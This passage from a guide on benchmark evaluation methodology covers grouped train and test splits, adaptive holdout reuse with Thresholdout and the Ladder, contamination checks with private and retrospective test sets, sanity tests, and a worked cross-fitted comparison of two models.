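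### Keeping relatives together

A random split doesn't give independent parts if the items come in families. Suppose 200 transcripts consist of 50 conversations in four versions each. If an evaluator randomly splits the transcripts in half, 88% of those in the reporting half will have at least one sibling in the tuning half. A threshold tuned to the quirks of one version will also suit the others, so the reporting half will not reveal the overfitting.

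Splitting related items between fitting and scoring can leak information, so all items from one conversation belong on the same side. The same applies to questions about one passage, translations of one prompt, and problems made from one template. When the split is by model, all versions, sizes and reasoning settings of a model belong on the same side, ideally along with any models built from it.

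Time can also link items. On 14 data sets with genuine timestamps, Roth found that splitting at random instead of by date raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. The effect was near zero on data without real change over time.

Grouping leaves fewer independent units on each side, 25 conversations instead of 100 transcripts, which widens the error bars. Most of that extra width would be needed under any split, because four versions of one conversation provide less evidence than four separate conversations. How coarse the groups should be depends on the claim. A company that will use a monitor only with its current customers can put transcripts from the same customer on both sides, but a claim about new customers requires keeping all of each customer's transcripts on one side.

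### Holdouts that developers use repeatedly

Held-out items protect the first score. If developers see that score, change their system and ask for another, the later systems depend on the held-out answers, even though nobody has trained on them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 variables and a label unrelated to them. They kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%.

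Their remedy, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the held-out data. On a benchmark with public and private items, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a system, and the program computes its average score on the public items and on the private ones.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, blurred with a little random noise, the program returns the public score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
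3. If they differ by more, it returns the private score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of four points, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment, though a reported accuracy could be off by up to four points. Most benchmarks are too small for the formal guarantee. By the theorem's formula, answering 100 queries to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one overfitted query, takes about 5.5 million private items. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitted queries Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the number of private items, and proposes another mechanism for confirming findings before publication.

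*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the narrower problem of a public leaderboard that has to be accurate only about each team's best entry so far. If a new entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin, the leaderboard shows its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team learns only that the new entry did not improve by the margin. In the version without a preset margin, the improvement must exceed one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the two entries.

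They tested the Ladder against an attack that requires no skill. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. Each kept submission agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds these advantages together. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions on a leaderboard of 4,000 questions give an apparent accuracy of 61%, as do 50 submissions on 200 questions. On fresh questions, the vote is right half the time. In their simulations, the attack greatly inflated scores on an ordinary leaderboard but caused only a small bias on the Ladder.

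When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on the competition site Kaggle, the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. This suggests that it does little harm to an honest contest, but this one had hardly any overfitting to prevent. On small benchmarks, the Ladder hides real progress. If the standard error of a difference is 3.5 points, a team whose system improves by two points will usually see no change. The protection also weakens when a team has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that submits dozens of private variants poses the same problem.

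### Private test sets and retrospective holdouts

Private items protect against contamination and against developers who tune on the test, but outsiders cannot inspect them and there are often fewer of them. GIM has 615 public problems and 205 private ones, so a score on the private part has a standard error about 1.7 times as large as one on the public part. Patel and colleagues kept all 820 problems private until they had tested the first models, which let them measure how far scores on the two parts differ when no model has seen either. The typical difference was 0.13 on the ability scale, but for one model in twenty it was 0.45 or more. For comparison, moving from the lowest to a high reasoning setting raised several models by 0.6 to 0.9. Comparing public and private scores can therefore detect heavy contamination but may miss a modest amount.

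If the original builders published everything, someone can still write a new test set later and compare scores on the two. The difficulty is showing that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which is where ImageNet-v2 ran into trouble. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, did this for the misconceptions category of TruthfulQA, without the questions that its builders had filtered against GPT-3, because that version of GPT-3 is no longer available. They required the new set to pass four checks:

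- Models trained before TruthfulQA came out score about the same on both sets.
- A language model trained to tell the two sets apart does no better than chance.
- People shown two old questions and one new one can't pick out the new one.
- The questions in the two sets are about equally similar in meaning.

Some of the 20 newer models scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. GPT-4's gap was 11 points.

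The difficulty check matters most, and it is fairly weak. For the three older models, the gaps between the sets were −1.3, −1.2 and −3.3 points, with margins of 2.8, 7.4 and 8.0. Margins that wide can't establish that the sets are equally hard, although the tightest result makes it unlikely that difficulty alone would produce a gap of 11 or 16 points. The older models are also weak, and two sets that are equally hard for weak models may not be equally hard for strong ones.

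The method also leaks, because Haimes and colleagues expect builders to revise the new questions until they pass the checks. The revised questions will then pass more easily than they should, so the final version needs testing with new volunteers and, if any are left, older models that were not used in the revisions.

### When fitting on all the items is acceptable

Using a separate set of items for fitting isn't always worthwhile. When a method fits few numbers on many items, the bias is small compared with the standard error. For example, suppose log losses vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.6. Fitting a calibration map with two numbers on the scored items makes the average log loss look 0.010 too low on 200 items, where the standard error is 0.042, and 0.001 too low on 2,000 items, where the standard error is 0.013. This reasoning doesn't apply to searches over many options,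 or to scales that add new fitted numbers with every item.

Steps that use no answers or labels are usually safe too, unless there are more columns than rows or the step merges rare categories.

Fitting on all the benchmark's items is also fine if the result only describes those items, as in a list of the questions that ten particular models most often got wrong. Saying that one model is better at programming goes further, because it applies to programming tasks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

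### Tests a reader can ask for

Readers rarely see the code, but they can ask the evaluators for a few results that are cheap to produce.

The evaluators enter one system twice, as both the "old" and the "new" system, and apply every step exactly as in the real comparison. The "new" system's lead should be zero apart from noise. This check exposes tuning applied to only one side and items selected because one system failed them.

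In a shuffled-label test, evaluators toss a coin for each item to decide whether to swap the two systems' answers, then rerun the whole analysis, including the fitting. They repeat this many times with new tosses. The average lead should be zero, and the spread shows how large a lead chance can produce. The test can't detect the leak if evaluators shuffle only after fitting. Even when they refit each time, it misses biases that affect both systems equally, such as a stretched difficulty scale.

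Patel and colleagues left out each of 47 entries in turn, refitted all the item parameters and rescored the omitted entry. The largest change in score was 0.063 and the typical change was 0.024, on a leaderboard that spans about three units. This is reassuring, but when they left out one reasoning setting of a model, its other settings stayed in the fit, so leaving out whole model families would have been a harder test.

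Evaluators can report raw and adjusted differences side by side. If the two agree, the fitted step hardly matters, and evaluators should be able to explain any disagreement. GIM's raw averages and fitted abilities correlate at about 0.99. One disagreement involves GPT-5.4's highest reasoning setting, which had a lower raw average than the setting below it because 2.3% of its attempts failed for technical reasons and the raw average counts those as wrong answers.

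### One comparison from start to finish

A hypothetical company wants to show that its new model answers questions about documents better than its old one. It has 400 questions, four on each of 100 documents. Both models work with a standard prompt, and the company has ten other prompts to try.

Its first draft uses the standard prompt for the old model and the best of the ten prompts for the new one. The old model gets 236 questions right and the new one 268, a lead of 8.0 points. With a standard error of 2.4 points, the 95% interval runs from 3.3 to 12.7.

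A reviewer asks for the old model to be compared with itself. With its own best prompt, it gets 246 items right, 2.5 points above its original score. Both scores come from the same model, so the gain doesn't reflect a better model, though some of it may come from a better prompt and some from luck.

The company then redoes the analysis, assigning whole documents to five folds of 80 questions each. For each fold, it picks each model's best prompt using the other four folds, then counts that prompt's correct answers in the remaining fold. It already has the new model's answers to all ten prompts and the old model's from the reviewer's test, so it doesn't need to run either model again.

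| Fold | Old model's prompt | Right answers | New model's prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No. 3 | 48 | No. 7 | 52 |
| 2 | No. 3 | 50 | No. 7 | 50 |
| 3 | No. 8 | 45 | No. 7 | 54 |
| 4 | No. 3 | 49 | No. 2 | 50 |
| 5 | No. 3 | 48 | No. 7 | 54 |
| Total | | 240 | | 260 |

With prompt 7, the new model would have answered 58 items in fold 4 correctly. Those answers don't count towards its score, because prompt 2 did slightly better on the other four folds. In the first draft, the same 58 answers were used both to choose the prompt and to score the model.

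The company publishes all the versions together:

| Prompts | Old model | New model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for both | 59.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 points |
| Standard for the old, best of ten for the new | 59.0% | 67.0% | 8.0 points |
| Best of ten for both, chosen on all questions | 61.5% | 67.0% | 5.5 points |
| Best of ten for both, cross-fitted | 60.0% | 65.0% | 5.0 points |

The first draft also treated the 400 questions as independent. The standard error computed from each document's totals is 2.8 points, so the interval for the cross-fitted lead runs from −0.5 to 10.5. The company shuffles the models' labels document by document and repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times. About 75 of the shuffles produce a lead of five points or more in either direction.

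The new model is probably better, but these questions aren't enough to confirm it. A single split would have been less precise, with a standard error of about 4.0 points on half the questions. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true five-point lead, the company needs about 1,000 questions, with the same number per document. The additional questions have to come from new documents.
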